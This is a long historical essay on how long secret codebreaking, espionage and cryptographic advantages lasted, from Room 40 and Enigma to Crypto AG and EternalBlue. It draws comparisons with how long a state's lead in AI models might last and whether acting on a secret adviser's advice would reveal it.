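Britain's codebreaking advantage in the First World War began when the German cruiser *Magdeburg* ran aground off a Russian island in the Baltic on 26 August 1914. A Russian officer found a forgotten naval codebook in the captain's cabin. It reached London on 13 October, according to HistoryNet. The Germans also disguised their code words by swapping letters, but British codebreakers had worked out the swaps by early November. Their unit became known as Room 40, after its office in the Admiralty.

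Room 40 often gave the navy less than a day's warning. On 23 January 1915 it read an order, sent at 10:25 that morning, for German ships to scout the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. British ships met them there 21 hours later and sank one. The warnings could also be dangerously incomplete. A month earlier the British had read plans for a raid on the English coast and sent part of their fleet to intercept it, without knowing that the whole German battle fleet had also sailed. The German commander could have destroyed the British force, but he thought he had met the entire British fleet and turned for home.

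Britain obtained three German naval codebooks in the opening months of the First World War, and Germany eventually replaced all of them, according to 1914-1918-online's *Room 40*. Room 40, Britain's naval codebreaking unit, kept up by solving the new ones. When it couldn't read messages, it could still follow ships by locating their radio transmissions. Its superiority over the German navy lasted four years, until the war ended.

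Britain lost its access to German diplomatic messages because of publicity. In 1917 newspapers printed the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. *The Room 40 Compromise*, a study by the American codebreaking agency NSA, describes the crisis this caused in the German Foreign Office. When the First World War ended, the Foreign Office switched to one-time pads, sheets of key numbers that a clerk uses for one message and then destroys. The British couldn't read the German delegation's messages from the Paris Peace Conference, and within a few years they stopped trying.

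### How Germany came to rely on Enigma

The German armed forces learned later, in 1923, when Winston Churchill's *The World Crisis* and the Royal Navy's official history revealed that Britain had read German naval messages. *Why some intel should remain secret* (2018), a post on a course blog, describes the Germans as completely unaware until then. That is wrong about the Foreign Office but may be right about the navy, which ordered 50 Enigma machines in 1925. An Enigma scrambled each letter by passing an electric current through several wired wheels, called rotors, which turned as the operator typed.

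NSA considers a second disclosure more important. In August 1925 Reginald Hall, the retired admiral who had overseen Room 40, let the American lawyer Amos Peaslee look through 10,000 decrypted German messages. Peaslee was looking for proof of German wartime sabotage in the United States and copied 264 of them. In March 1927 he filed the copies in a claim for damages, which gave Germany access to them.

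Two weeks after the first filing, the German army met Enigma's manufacturer about adding a plugboard, a panel of cables that swapped pairs of letters. The army planned to swap six pairs at a time. There are about 100 billion ways to choose six pairs, and each could be combined with any arrangement of the rotors. The Foreign Office also began buying more equipment to print one-time pads.

NSA probably gives the lawsuit too much credit, although the timing is striking. The manufacturer had applied for a patent on variable plugging in August 1926, seven months before the decrypts arrived. About two-thirds of the Foreign Office's recorded spending on cipher security from 1927 to 1933 went on a single bill in June 1931. NSA also overlooks Churchill's book when it states that nobody else had disclosed anything about Room 40 before November 1925. The two explanations are reasonably compatible, since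 the publications of 1923 could have made a cipher machine attractive and the lawsuit could have made the army hurry to improve it. Under either explanation, revealing an earlier codebreaking success made messages harder to read in the Second World War.

### Poland's break

Polish codebreakers noticed in 1928 that Germany had begun using a cipher machine. In 1932 they hired three mathematicians, including Marian Rejewski (Wilcox, 2024, *Solving the Enigma*). Rejewski wrote equations for the wiring of the rotors, but they had too many unknowns. Enigma documents that French intelligence had bought from a German official and passed to Poland supplied some of the missing values. By the end of the year Rejewski had worked out the wiring, and Poland could build its own copies of the machine.

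The Poles still had to find the settings for each message, and they later built a machine, the *bomba*, that did this within two hours. In 1938 Germany changed how operators sent the starting position for each message, then gave them two more rotors to choose from. The machine still held three rotors at a time, so the number of possible arrangements rose from 6 to 60 (5 × 4 × 3). Rejewski worked out the wiring of the new rotors too, but Poland would have needed ten times as much machinery to test all the arrangements. A state that stole an AI model but had too few chips to run it would be in the same position.

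On 25 and 26 July 1939, five weeks before Germany invaded Poland, the Poles told Britain and France that they had broken Enigma and gave them copies of the machine. They had kept the break secret even from the French, who had supplied the documents. Work that had taken Poland more than six years reached its allies in two days. The British had never thought to try connecting the plugboard to the rotors in plain alphabetical order, and were astonished to learn that Germany had done so.

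### Ultra

Britain's codebreakers worked at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London. Ultra was the British code name for intelligence from the enemy's more important ciphers. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later led the writing of the official history, summarized Ultra's effects in a lecture, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992).

Different parts of the German forces used different Enigma settings, called keys, which changed daily, so Bletchley had to break each key separately and repeatedly. By the spring of 1940 it was regularly reading some air force messages. But Britain had no secure way to get the results to commanders and no experience in using them, so according to Hinsley the decrypts contributed almost nothing for another year.

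In North Africa, access to German army messages came and went within months:

- From mid-September to the end of November 1941, Bletchley read the army's keys, which helped the British push back Erwin Rommel's forces.
- In early December it lost them.
- From January to June 1942, Germany read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo, while Rommel advanced towards Egypt.
- In mid-April Bletchley recovered one army key, but at first it read the messages at least a week late.
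- From June it read two army keys with an average delay of 24 hours, and it broke other keys that summer.

Hinsley thinks the British then had better intelligence than any force in any other land campaign of the war. Half a year earlier, Rommel had been better informed than the British.

### Two navies reading each other's messages

The German navy used Enigma more carefully. Its operators chose three rotors from eight, which gives 336 possible orders. Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* explains that Bletchley first read the main naval cipher without delay in June and July 1941, with keys the Royal Navy had captured from two weather ships. From August it could find the keys by analysis. The Admiralty used the decrypts to send convoys around German U-boats.

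Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, suspected that the Allies were reading his messages. The German high command assured him that nobody could break Enigma and suggested that aircraft or a traitor might be the explanation. Dönitz still had a fourth rotor added to the U-boats' machines, and on 1 February 1942 they began using it for a separate cipher covering the Atlantic and the Mediterranean.

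Bletchley already knew the wiring of the new rotor, because a U-boat had used it too early by mistake, but it still lost access to the U-boats' messages for ten and a half months. Its machines, called bombes, needed a correct guess at part of a message, known as a crib. The best cribs came from the U-boats' weather reports, and the German navy had just issued a new edition of the codebook for those reports.

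The blackout in reading U-boat messages ended partly because Dönitz's machines had to stay compatible with the rest of the navy's. At one of its 26 settings, the fourth rotor made no difference, so the machine worked like the old one. On 30 October 1942 British sailors took codebooks, including the new weather edition, from the sinking U-559, and two of them drowned while looking for more. Bletchley could now make cribs again. It then discovered that the U-boats encrypted weather reports with the fourth rotor at the setting that made no difference, so a search that would have taken a bombe 442 hours took 17. On 13 December Bletchley sent the Admiralty the positions of more than a dozen U-boats.

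Germany had been reading the convoys' messages for much of the same time. The British and American navies shared Naval Cipher No. 3. To use it, a clerk replaced words with numbers from a codebook, then disguised them by adding numbers from a set of tables. If several messages used the same part of a table, codebreakers could compare them and remove the added numbers. The navies sent so much convoy traffic in this cipher that such overlaps were common, and three overlapping messages were usually enough for the Germans to read part of the text.

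According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, Germany read 80% of the messages in Naval Cipher No. 3 in December 1942. The percentage overstates how useful they were, because many were decrypted too late. *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942*, a British list, gives delays of two to 20 days for messages in this cipher. However, it covers only a handful of cases, and by early 1943 the Germans could sometimes read a convoy's orders ten to 20 hours before it was due to carry them out.

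The dates show how often the advantage in the Atlantic changed hands:

| Period | Could Bletchley read the Atlantic U-boats? | Could Germany read the convoy cipher? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 1941 to January 1942 | Yes | Little at first |
| February to mid-December 1942 | No | Yes |
| Mid-December 1942 to February 1943 | Yes, often after a day or more | No, because of new British precautions |
| February to 9 March 1943 | Yes, often after a day or more | Yes |
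| 10 to 19 March 1943 | No | Yes |
| 20 March to 10 June 1943 | On most days | Yes |
| After 10 June 1943 | Yes, usually within a day from September | Only two confirmed cases |

The gap in March 1943 came at a bad time for the Allies. Germany had issued another edition of the weather codebook, and Bletchley needed nine days to find different cribs. On 13 March the Allies ordered convoy HX 229 to turn east to avoid U-boats. About 26 hours later, a group of U-boats suddenly received orders to move in the same direction. *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking unit OP-20-G, concludes that the Germans had probably read at least part of the convoy's order. The Germans called the battle that followed their greatest success yet against a convoy.

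#### How the Allies found out

Germany lost the ability to read the Allied convoy cipher because the Allies were reading Enigma. OP-20-G's analysts had begun to suspect that the cipher was compromised in February 1943, when U-boats moved very precisely into the path of another convoy. They warned their superiors on 26 February, but suspicion wasn't enough to justify replacing a cipher that two navies used across an ocean. The U-boats might have found the convoy through aircraft, spies or luck.

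In May, analysts found proof that the Germans were reading the Allied convoy cipher. An escort had reported that its convoy was at 43°56′ north, 48°27′ west at 21:30 on 6 May. A German message gave the convoy's position at the same time as 43°57′ north, 48°25′ west, which was the middle of a square on the German naval map. The analysts took several days to match the two because their own navy hadn't been giving them all the convoy messages. The Allies replaced the cipher on 10 June, three and a half months after the first warning.

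A German naval intelligence bulletin warned that an enemy who learned its ciphers had been broken would change them and destroy "the work of months - even years". The bulletin told staff to rephrase decrypts before radioing them and never to mention the source. OP-20-G doubted that it could have proved the break if the Germans had followed these rules.

After June, German analysts could still follow many convoys without decrypting any messages, because the convoys sailed on a regular schedule and the Allies announced each one with radio messages in a fixed order. The Allies also saw signs of German success against the replacement cipher in October and November, but never again on the earlier scale.

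### Purple and JN-25

The United States had a similar advantage over Japan. From early 1939, Japan's Foreign Ministry encrypted its most important messages with a cipher machine that the Americans called Purple. American army codebreakers had been reading messages from its predecessor, and they took about 18 months to solve the new machine, succeeding in September 1940. They built a copy without ever having seen the original. The intelligence they obtained from Japanese diplomatic messages had the cover name Magic.

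This access lasted nearly five years, much longer than most access to Atlantic codes. Japan kept using Purple until the end of the war, even though Germany warned it in 1941 that the Americans were reading its messages. The decrypts were also useful in Europe. Hinsley notes that reports from the Japanese in Berlin helped the Allies locate German divisions before the invasion of France.

Purple also shows the limits of reading one cipher. In December 1941 the Americans read Japan's note breaking off negotiations before the Japanese embassy delivered it. But they didn't know that Japan was about to attack Pearl Harbor, because the Japanese navy had not told Japan's diplomats.

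Japan sent its naval plans in a different system, which the Americans called JN-25. It combined a codebook with added numbers, much like Naval Cipher No. 3. Japan introduced it in June 1939, replaced the codebook in December 1940 and changed the added numbers a few days before Pearl Harbor. The Americans could read only fragments at the time. By May 1942 they could read enough to foresee the attack on Midway. Japan had meant to change the codebook on 1 April, but trouble distributing the new one delayed the switch until 28 May, one week before the battle. After that change and another in August, the Americans needed several months to recover.

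Japan delivered its new codebooks two months late. If it had kept to the original date, the Americans would probably have known much less about the Midway plan and might not have won one of the most important battles of the war.

### Why the Allies stayed ahead

The Allies could not read the Atlantic U-boat cipher for almost a quarter of the time between June 1941 and the German surrender in May 1945. Yet Hinsley says they had superior intelligence by the end of 1941 and kept it until the end of the war. Similarly, a state that develops an AI capability may be the only one to have it for just a few months, yet stay ahead for years.

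Most interruptions to codebreaking happened without the rival discovering the break. The Germans replaced their weather codebook on a schedule, and the Japanese did much the same with JN-25. The German navy added a fourth rotor to Enigma because it suspected a break, but Dönitz never had proof. Among the major cases, only Naval Cipher No. 3 was clearly replaced because its users had proved that the enemy was reading it.

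The Allies usually recovered because, even after a codebook changed, they still knew how Enigma worked, how German operators wrote and which mistakes those operators made. They also read many systems at once, and a message they couldn't read in one cipher was often also sent in another that they could. For example, a hand cipher that German dockyards used provided many of the cribs for naval Enigma.

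The Allies also spent heavily. British industry built about 210 bombes during the war. By mid-November 1943 the US Navy had 50 faster, four-rotor bombes running and another 30 installed. Before these machines arrived, access to the U-boats' messages had depended on captured books and could end when the Germans issued a new edition. With the machines, the Allies could usually read the messages within a day.

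Germany had fewer alternatives when it lost access to a code. According to an NSA study, its success against the major British naval systems peaked in 1940 and 1942 and dropped for the last time in June 1943. The study attributes every drop to British improvements. After the British introduced a new codebook, the Germans needed five to seven months to make good progress against it. As far as American naval historians could tell, the Germans never broke the Allies' best cipher machines. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence* concludes that they therefore had good information about convoys but no reliable warning of any major Allied landing.

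### What the advantage was worth

The clearest effect was at sea. From March through June 1941, U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month. In the second half of the year, when Bletchley was reading their messages, the average fell to 120,000 tons.

The difference over six months is about 970,000 tons. Hinsley cites a higher estimate of 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships, which allows for the growing number of U-boats at sea. More U-boats would surely have sunk more ships, but nobody knows how many more. Erskine calls an estimate of 1.5 to 2 million tons over-simplistic and says only that Ultra saved hundreds of thousands of tons. He does give a figure of 500,000 to 750,000 tons for December 1942 and January 1943, just after the blackout.

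On land, knowing the enemy's plans didn't guarantee victory. The British read full details of the German attack on Crete in May 1941 in good time. They inflicted heavy losses, but the Germans still took the island. At El Alamein, in October 1942, Hinsley thinks Ultra mattered less than the Allies' five-to-one superiority in tanks and aircraft. In the last nine months of the war, Allied commanders had more decrypts than ever but suffered setbacks at Arnhem and in the Ardennes that they might have avoided by considering the decrypts more carefully.

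Hinsley estimates how much Ultra shortened the war by asking what would have happened without it. He argues that in 1942 only Ultra kept Rommel from conquering Egypt, and that losing Egypt would have delayed Allied control of the Mediterranean by at least a year. Without Ultra the Allies would still have beaten the U-boats eventually, but too late to invade France in 1944. By 1945 Germany would have had stronger defences there, as well as new submarines and jet aircraft, so he thinks the Allies might have had to wait until 1946 to invade. The British Academy's memoir of Hinsley gives his estimate as at least one year and perhaps two.

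He rejects the claim that Ultra won the war. Britain survived until the middle of 1941 with little help from it, and the Soviet Union survived the first German offensives with none, as far as he knew. He thinks that once the United States had joined them, the Allies would have won even without Ultra.

Erskine agrees that naval Enigma helped to shorten the war but doesn't think anybody can say by how much. He guesses that without access to the Atlantic cipher, the invasion of France would probably have slipped to 1945. Other methods also helped the Allies find U-boats. Wilcox points out that the British had considerable success locating them by their radio signals, even when they couldn't read the messages. In the decisive battles of spring 1943, the Allies also had better radar and more aircraft over the Atlantic.

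A longer delay to the invasion wouldn't necessarily have prolonged the war by the same amount. The Soviet army might have reached Berlin without a western front, or Germany might have held out longer in the east. The United States had an atomic bomb by the summer of 1945, and if it had used the bomb on Germany that autumn, the war in Europe might have lasted only a few months longer than it did. Hinsley raises both questions and says nobody can answer them, so his estimate of one or two years is best read as how much earlier Ultra might have made the invasion of France.

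## Cryptographic and intelligence advantages since 1945

After Germany and Japan surrendered, American codebreakers turned to Soviet codes. They soon gained an advantage comparable to their wartime ones, but lost nearly all of it within months in 1948. Some other secret Cold War advantages lasted for decades.

### Soviet messages before and after 1948

The US Army had been collecting Soviet diplomatic telegrams since 1939, and on 1 February 1943 it began studying them in a project later named Venona. Many turned out to be reports about spying. According to NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), Soviet clerks encrypted the telegrams with a codebook and one-time pads. Nobody can break such a message if the clerk uses each pad page only once, but the Soviet centre that made the pads had apparently duplicated some pages. The codebreakers compared messages that shared a page, as the Germans had done with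 the Allied convoy cipher, and began to reconstruct the codebook.

This work was slow, and in 1946 the codebreakers were reading messages from 1944. They eventually read 49% of the KGB's 1944 messages from New York to Moscow, but only 1.8% of those from 1942, when there were few duplicate pages.

Moscow learned about Venona early. William Weisband, who worked in the codebreakers' Russian section from 1945, was a KGB agent. From 1949 to 1951, Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who also spied for Moscow, regularly received summaries of the translations. But the Soviet Union couldn't take back messages that the Americans had already recorded. Work on them continued until 1980 and exposed many spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed on atomic secrets.

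The Americans were also reading current messages from the Soviet armed forces, police and industry, but during 1948 every one of these ciphers became unreadable. The Soviet Union had replaced its codes, procedures and even equipment in less than a year, according to the CIA (2001). *The Korean War*, an NSA history (Hatch and Benson, 2000), connects the loss with Weisband and calls it perhaps the most significant in the history of American intelligence. Weisband had joined the Russian section about three years earlier, so Moscow may have taken a long time to act on his reports, or he may have taken a long time to learn enough.

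The loss gets some blame for American ignorance before the Korean War, but neglect also played a part. In June 1950 the equivalent of two people were working on North Korean messages, and nobody had processed the 200 or so on hand. When analysts reviewed those messages in 1952, they found none that would have warned of the invasion.

### The Walker spy ring

In October 1967 John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who was short of money, took the next month's settings, or key list, for an American cipher machine to the Soviet embassy in Washington. In January 1968 he delivered a key list for a newer machine, the KW-7. Later that month North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* with a KW-7 on board, and an aircraft soon flew almost 800 pounds of cargo, presumably from the ship, to Moscow. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) says that the Soviet Union could then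 read American naval messages until the navy completely changed its system.

The navy knew it had lost the KW-7, the most widely used cipher machine in the American forces, but kept the model in service. The U.S. Naval Institute suggests that the cost of such equipment helped Walker. An enemy with the machine still needs the keys, so continuing to use it would have been fairly safe if nobody had been selling the keys.

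Walker later recruited a friend, his brother and his son. The FBI estimated that he compromised at least a million messages, according to WRVO (2014). Few commentators believe Walker's claim that he mostly sold old keys, which would have been less useful for following ships but could still decrypt recorded messages. Boris Solomatin, the KGB officer who recruited Walker, said the material also helped Moscow understand how the American military "actually thinks".

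The FBI arrested Walker on 20 May 1985, 17 years and seven months after his visit to the embassy. There is no sign that American counterintelligence had suspected a leak. Walker's former wife reported him in November 1984, but the agent who interviewed her thought she had been drinking and recommended no action. A supervisor found the report a month later during a routine check of old files. Without that check, the Soviet advantage might have lasted longer.

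### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million. *The Washington Post* obtained both agencies' internal histories of the operation, and the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries* reprints the *Post*'s account.

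Crypto sold secure machines to friendly governments and weakened ones to most others. A weakened machine produced a stream of characters that looked random but repeated itself soon enough for NSA's computers to find the pattern. The repetition could cut the time needed to break a message from months to seconds. At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that NSA decoded came from Crypto's machines.

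Customers and employees had many reasons for suspicion:

- In 1977 the company fired an engineer who had repaired the weakness in Syria's machines.
- In 1982 Argentina concluded that its machines had betrayed it during the Falklands War.
- In 1986 President Reagan described intercepted Libyan messages in a speech.
- In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, who knew nothing about the weakened machines and spoke to the press after his release.
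- In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* described NSA's secret meetings with the company.

The operation survived all of this. Its designers chose weaknesses that ordinary statistical tests would miss and that the company could blame on human error. A Crypto adviser told Argentina that NSA had probably broken an outdated voice scrambler, and Argentina kept buying the main product. After the publicity of the 1990s, at least six countries suspended or cancelled their contracts, but Iran started buying again almost at once. Many governments never got around to replacing their machines.

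Germany sold its share to the CIA, which became the sole owner in June 1994, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. By then the company needed American money to stay in business, and strong encryption from other suppliers was spreading. The CIA sold the company's assets in 2018, after 48 years.

The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto's machines, because they suspected the company's ties to the West. The operation therefore shows how long a strong state can exploit weaker ones that depend on foreign technology, but it is poor evidence of how long either the United States or China could exploit the other.

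### The atomic bomb and the jet fighter

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and held a monopoly for four years and one month, until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949.

Espionage shortened the time the Soviet Union needed to build an atomic bomb. In April 1945 Moscow told its New York office that Fuchs's information on the bomb was "of great value". Hatch and Benson find it "inconceivable" that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by the start of the Korean War without espionage. If they are right, spying saved at least ten months. Most historians' estimates are between one and three years.

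The next Soviet bomb design offers a check on these estimates. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium bomb, and two years later, in September 1951, Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own. That gap fits the middle of the historians' range of one to three years. However, spies couldn't supply uranium, which was scarce in the Soviet Union at first. If uranium set the pace, a stolen design would have saved less time. If the historians' range is right, the monopoly would have lasted five to seven years without spies, so spying shortened it by between a fifth and two-fifths.

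The effect of espionage is harder to isolate for jet aircraft. Haynes and Klehr (2017) say in *Venona* that William Perl, an American aeronautical scientist, gave Moscow secret test results that helped it quickly overcome the American lead in jets. But Britain had also sold the Soviet Union jet engines in 1946, and Soviet engineers copied them for the MiG-15, which surprised American pilots over Korea. Nobody can say how much time Perl saved, because the purchased engines and the skill of Soviet engineers also contributed.

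### Secrets that outsiders rediscovered

#### Public-key cryptography

With an ordinary cipher, sender and receiver need the same secret key, and somebody has to deliver it safely. Public-key cryptography removes this problem. The receiver publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps a different one for decrypting them.

In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, showed that two people could in principle send each other secret messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and in 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a public channel. GCHQ kept all three discoveries secret until 1997, but outsiders made them independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method like Williamson's. A year later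 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a method like Cocks's, now known as RSA.

GCHQ therefore had the idea to itself for six years, Cocks's method for about four and Williamson's for about two. It gained little from being first, because it didn't make practical use of the discoveries in those years. An AI laboratory could waste a lead in the same way if its government is slow to use a new model.

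#### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. By 1974 IBM's team knew a powerful way of attacking such ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts two messages, *m* and *m*′, and studies how the difference between them changes inside the cipher. DES mixes in the key *k* with an operation called XOR (⊕), which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The key then cancels out:

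(*m* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*m*′ ⊕ *k*) = *m* ⊕ *m*′

So the attacker knows the difference at this point without knowing the key. Next, DES sends the bits through lookup tables, which make some differences more likely than others. In one example from *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), eight of 32 possible pairs produce the same output difference, whereas an even spread would give two. An attacker who follows the likely differences through all 16 rounds of the cipher can work out parts of the key.

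IBM chose the tables in DES to make this attack as hard as possible. The attack requires the target's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker. After discussions with NSA, IBM kept its reasons for choosing the tables secret, because explaining them would have revealed the attack and weakened the "competitive advantage" of the United States in cryptography.

Outsiders began to find differential cryptanalysis in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against a Japanese cipher. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and several papers by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon followed. It had stayed secret for 14 to 16 years. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that they learned IBM had already known of the method only shortly before their book went to the publisher.

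The tables had been public all along. Researchers worked out several of IBM's design rules from them, yet many people suspected a deliberate weakness in the tables, which actually had a hidden strength. A public product can therefore contain a secret for years without revealing it. But publication dates show only when open researchers found the attack. Soviet codebreakers could have found it earlier and kept it secret, as NSA did.

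### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a piece of NSA software that used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to take over other computers on a network. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years. After learning that somebody had stolen it, the agency reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017.

On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the program. Four weeks later, the WannaCry attack used it to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch. The American government blamed North Korea, which might have needed years to develop such a tool itself. Stolen model weights could spread just as fast, but unlike a published exploit, a frontier model doesn't run on ordinary computers. An exploit also loses its value as people patch their machines, while no similar fix would reduce the value of a model that gives good advice.

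### The discoveries of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have been there for anyone to find since these ciphers came into use.

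The companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

Two independent discoveries within months suggest that the secret won't stay exclusive for nearly as long as 16 years. In July, Anthropic had already reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature system. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes the attack, which took 60 hours to find after experts had examined HAWK for two years. If finding the newer weaknesses mostly requires a good enough model, Chinese developers could find them once their models match the unreleased American ones.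 Based on the measured gaps, that might happen as early as 2027. Developers also know from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find, although it doesn't name the affected ciphers.

For now, the American government may know how to attack ciphers that its rivals still use. But it has urged everyone to switch to the new standards, which will gradually end that advantage. As with Venona, switching won't protect messages that someone has already recorded.

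### How long the advantages lasted

| Route of loss | Advantage | Period | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Betrayal, then countermeasure | American reading of current Soviet messages | 1945 to 1948 | About 3 years |
| Betrayal | Soviet reading of US naval messages | October 1967 to May 1985 | 17 years 7 months |
| Espionage and the rival's own work | American monopoly of the atomic bomb | July 1945 to August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
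| Countermeasure, as customers changed suppliers | Crypto AG's weakened machines | June 1970 to 2018 | 48 years, in decline from the 1990s |
| Rediscovery | GCHQ's idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 to 1976 | 6 years |
| Rediscovery | Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 to 1990 | Up to 16 years |
| Publication | EternalBlue | About 2012 to April 2017 | Over 5 years |

The median is six years, and even the shortest is about five times Chinese AI models' average lag of seven months. In wartime, access to a single cipher often lasted only months because both sides frequently changed codebooks and procedures.

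These cases are a biased sample, since an advantage that lasts longer has more chances to become known. Suppose half of all secret advantages last six months and half last ten years, and each has the same small chance of exposure in any month. The long ones have 20 times as many chances to be exposed, so they make up about 95% of the known cases. The known cases therefore average nine and a half years, while the true average is just over five. Some of the best-kept secrets are presumably still secret, which biases the sample in the other direction. The public learned the truth about Crypto AG only because somebody gave journalists the internal histories.

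### Whether the record applies to AI

The Soviet Union ended the American codebreaking advantage in 1948 by changing its ciphers, but a government whose rival has a better AI adviser has to get one as good. A spy who reports only that the better model exists should therefore do less damage than one who reveals that a cipher has been broken, because the report gives the trailing government a reason to hurry but little help in catching up.

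The atomic bomb is a closer comparison, because the Soviet Union could end the American monopoly only by building a bomb itself. Hiroshima had shown the world that the weapon worked, much as a public release shows what a new AI model can do. But even with the design, Soviet engineers had to build an entire industry before they had one bomb. A state that steals model weights may need only a few hundred chips, which it can probably get within months. People can also buy access to most of the best AI models for a few dollars, whereas the United States did not sell the use of its atomic bombs.

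The secrets that lasted longest before rediscovery belonged to organisations with no reason to advertise them. GCHQ sold nothing based on Ellis's idea for public-key encryption, so outsiders had no product to examine and didn't know that anyone had solved the problem. AI companies, by contrast, sell their models to millions of people, and competitors can test the models, train on their answers and hire the companies' staff. Competitors reproduced OpenAI's reasoning models within months.

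Far more people are also looking for advances in AI than there were outsiders working on cryptography in the 1970s. If a small group of outsiders took 15 years to find differential cryptanalysis, 20 times as many people, all searching independently, might need only nine months. This is a rough estimate because researchers learn from each other, but it suggests that most of the difference between 16 years and a few months could come from the size of the field.

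The longer durations are therefore most relevant to what a government develops in secret, such as its own method of training a model on past negotiations. AI could shorten even these durations, because a rival can use thousands of AI agents to improve its own adviser, and they may find the same method independently.

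## How acting on good advice can reveal its source

A government can reveal that it has a secret adviser by following the adviser's advice. Leaders benefit from the advice only if they follow it, but if they then keep doing better than their rival expects, the rival may start to wonder why. The Saltzman Institute's *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* uses the term "clandestine capabilities" for military assets that work only while they stay secret. Codebreaking is a clear example, but an AI adviser is a weaker one because good advice is still good after the rival learns its source.

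### How many good decisions a rival has to see

Suppose a rival sees a 10% chance that its opponent has a superior adviser. With ordinary advice, 55% of the opponent's major decisions would turn out well. With the superior adviser, 70% would. After each decision the rival can update its estimate by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this outcome with the adviser ÷ chance without it)

A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Each good outcome multiplies the odds by 0.70 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.27, and each bad one by 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.67. The rival needs odds of 9 to 1 to be 90% sure, so the evidence has to multiply the starting odds by 81.

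Nineteen good outcomes in a row would be enough, but even with the superior adviser the chance of such a run is only about one in 900. With the usual mixture of good and bad outcomes,

decisions needed ≈ ln 81 ÷ (0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.55) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.45)) ≈ 4.39 ÷ 0.047 ≈ 93

After 93 decisions, the rival's confidence still depends a lot on luck. It has slightly less than an even chance of being 90% sure that the superior adviser exists, and in about a fifth of cases it would still think the adviser probably doesn't exist.

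Outsiders also misjudge outcomes, since much of what a government wanted from a decision may be secret. The table shows how much this slows the rival down, and how much a stronger adviser speeds it up:

| Situation | Decisions needed | Time, at one major decision a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic example | 93 | Almost 8 years |
| The rival misjudges a fifth of outcomes | 267 | 22 years |
| The adviser makes good outcomes 90% likely | 15 | 15 months |

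During a seven-month lead, the rival would see seven such decisions. Even if all seven turned out well, its estimate would rise only from 10% to 38%. The calculation also assumes that the rival knows the 55% figure. In practice, it could just as easily credit the results to a capable new foreign minister. Most governments already expect their rivals to use AI, so the rival might start with a higher estimate, but even starting at 50%, it would need about 47 decisions.

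A rival can detect the use of AI much faster when it can judge every move. In the board game Go, programs now play far better than any human. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used a strong program to estimate how much each human move reduced the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. They tested the measure on a 13-year-old professional who had secretly used a program in an online match. Her first 50 moves in that match reduced her chance of winning by an average of 1.02 percentage points each, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 matches, and their quality varied much less.

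The researchers already knew which match to examine, so the test doesn't show how often they would suspect an honest player. A government could try something similar by asking its own model what it would have done in the opponent's place. But the government would have trouble finding 50 comparable decisions unless the opponent used its adviser for routine work such as customs disputes.

### How the Allies hid their decrypts

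The Allies protected their Ultra decrypts by giving the enemy another explanation for each success. When decrypts showed that supply ships were sailing to North Africa, the British sent aircraft or submarines to search for them and let the enemy see the search. The Axis concluded that ordinary reconnaissance was finding its ships, and believed the Allies had about 400 submarines in the Mediterranean when they had 25. The British also sent other aircraft to search empty sea at the same time, so that their crews wouldn't wonder why a single search always succeeded.

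Once, a convoy of five ships left Naples at a critical moment in the desert fighting, and there was no time to arrange a sighting. The decision whether to attack went to Churchill, and the Allies sank all five ships. They then sent a radio message congratulating an invented spy in Naples. Some accounts say the Germans decrypted the message and believed it.

Britain also restricted who saw the decrypts. In the field, a liaison officer showed the commander a summary, stayed while he read it, then took it back and destroyed it. The German navy was less careful with its decrypts. OP-20-G found that German naval codebreakers sent a weekly bulletin to 22 recipients, considerably more than the US Navy usually allowed for such reports.

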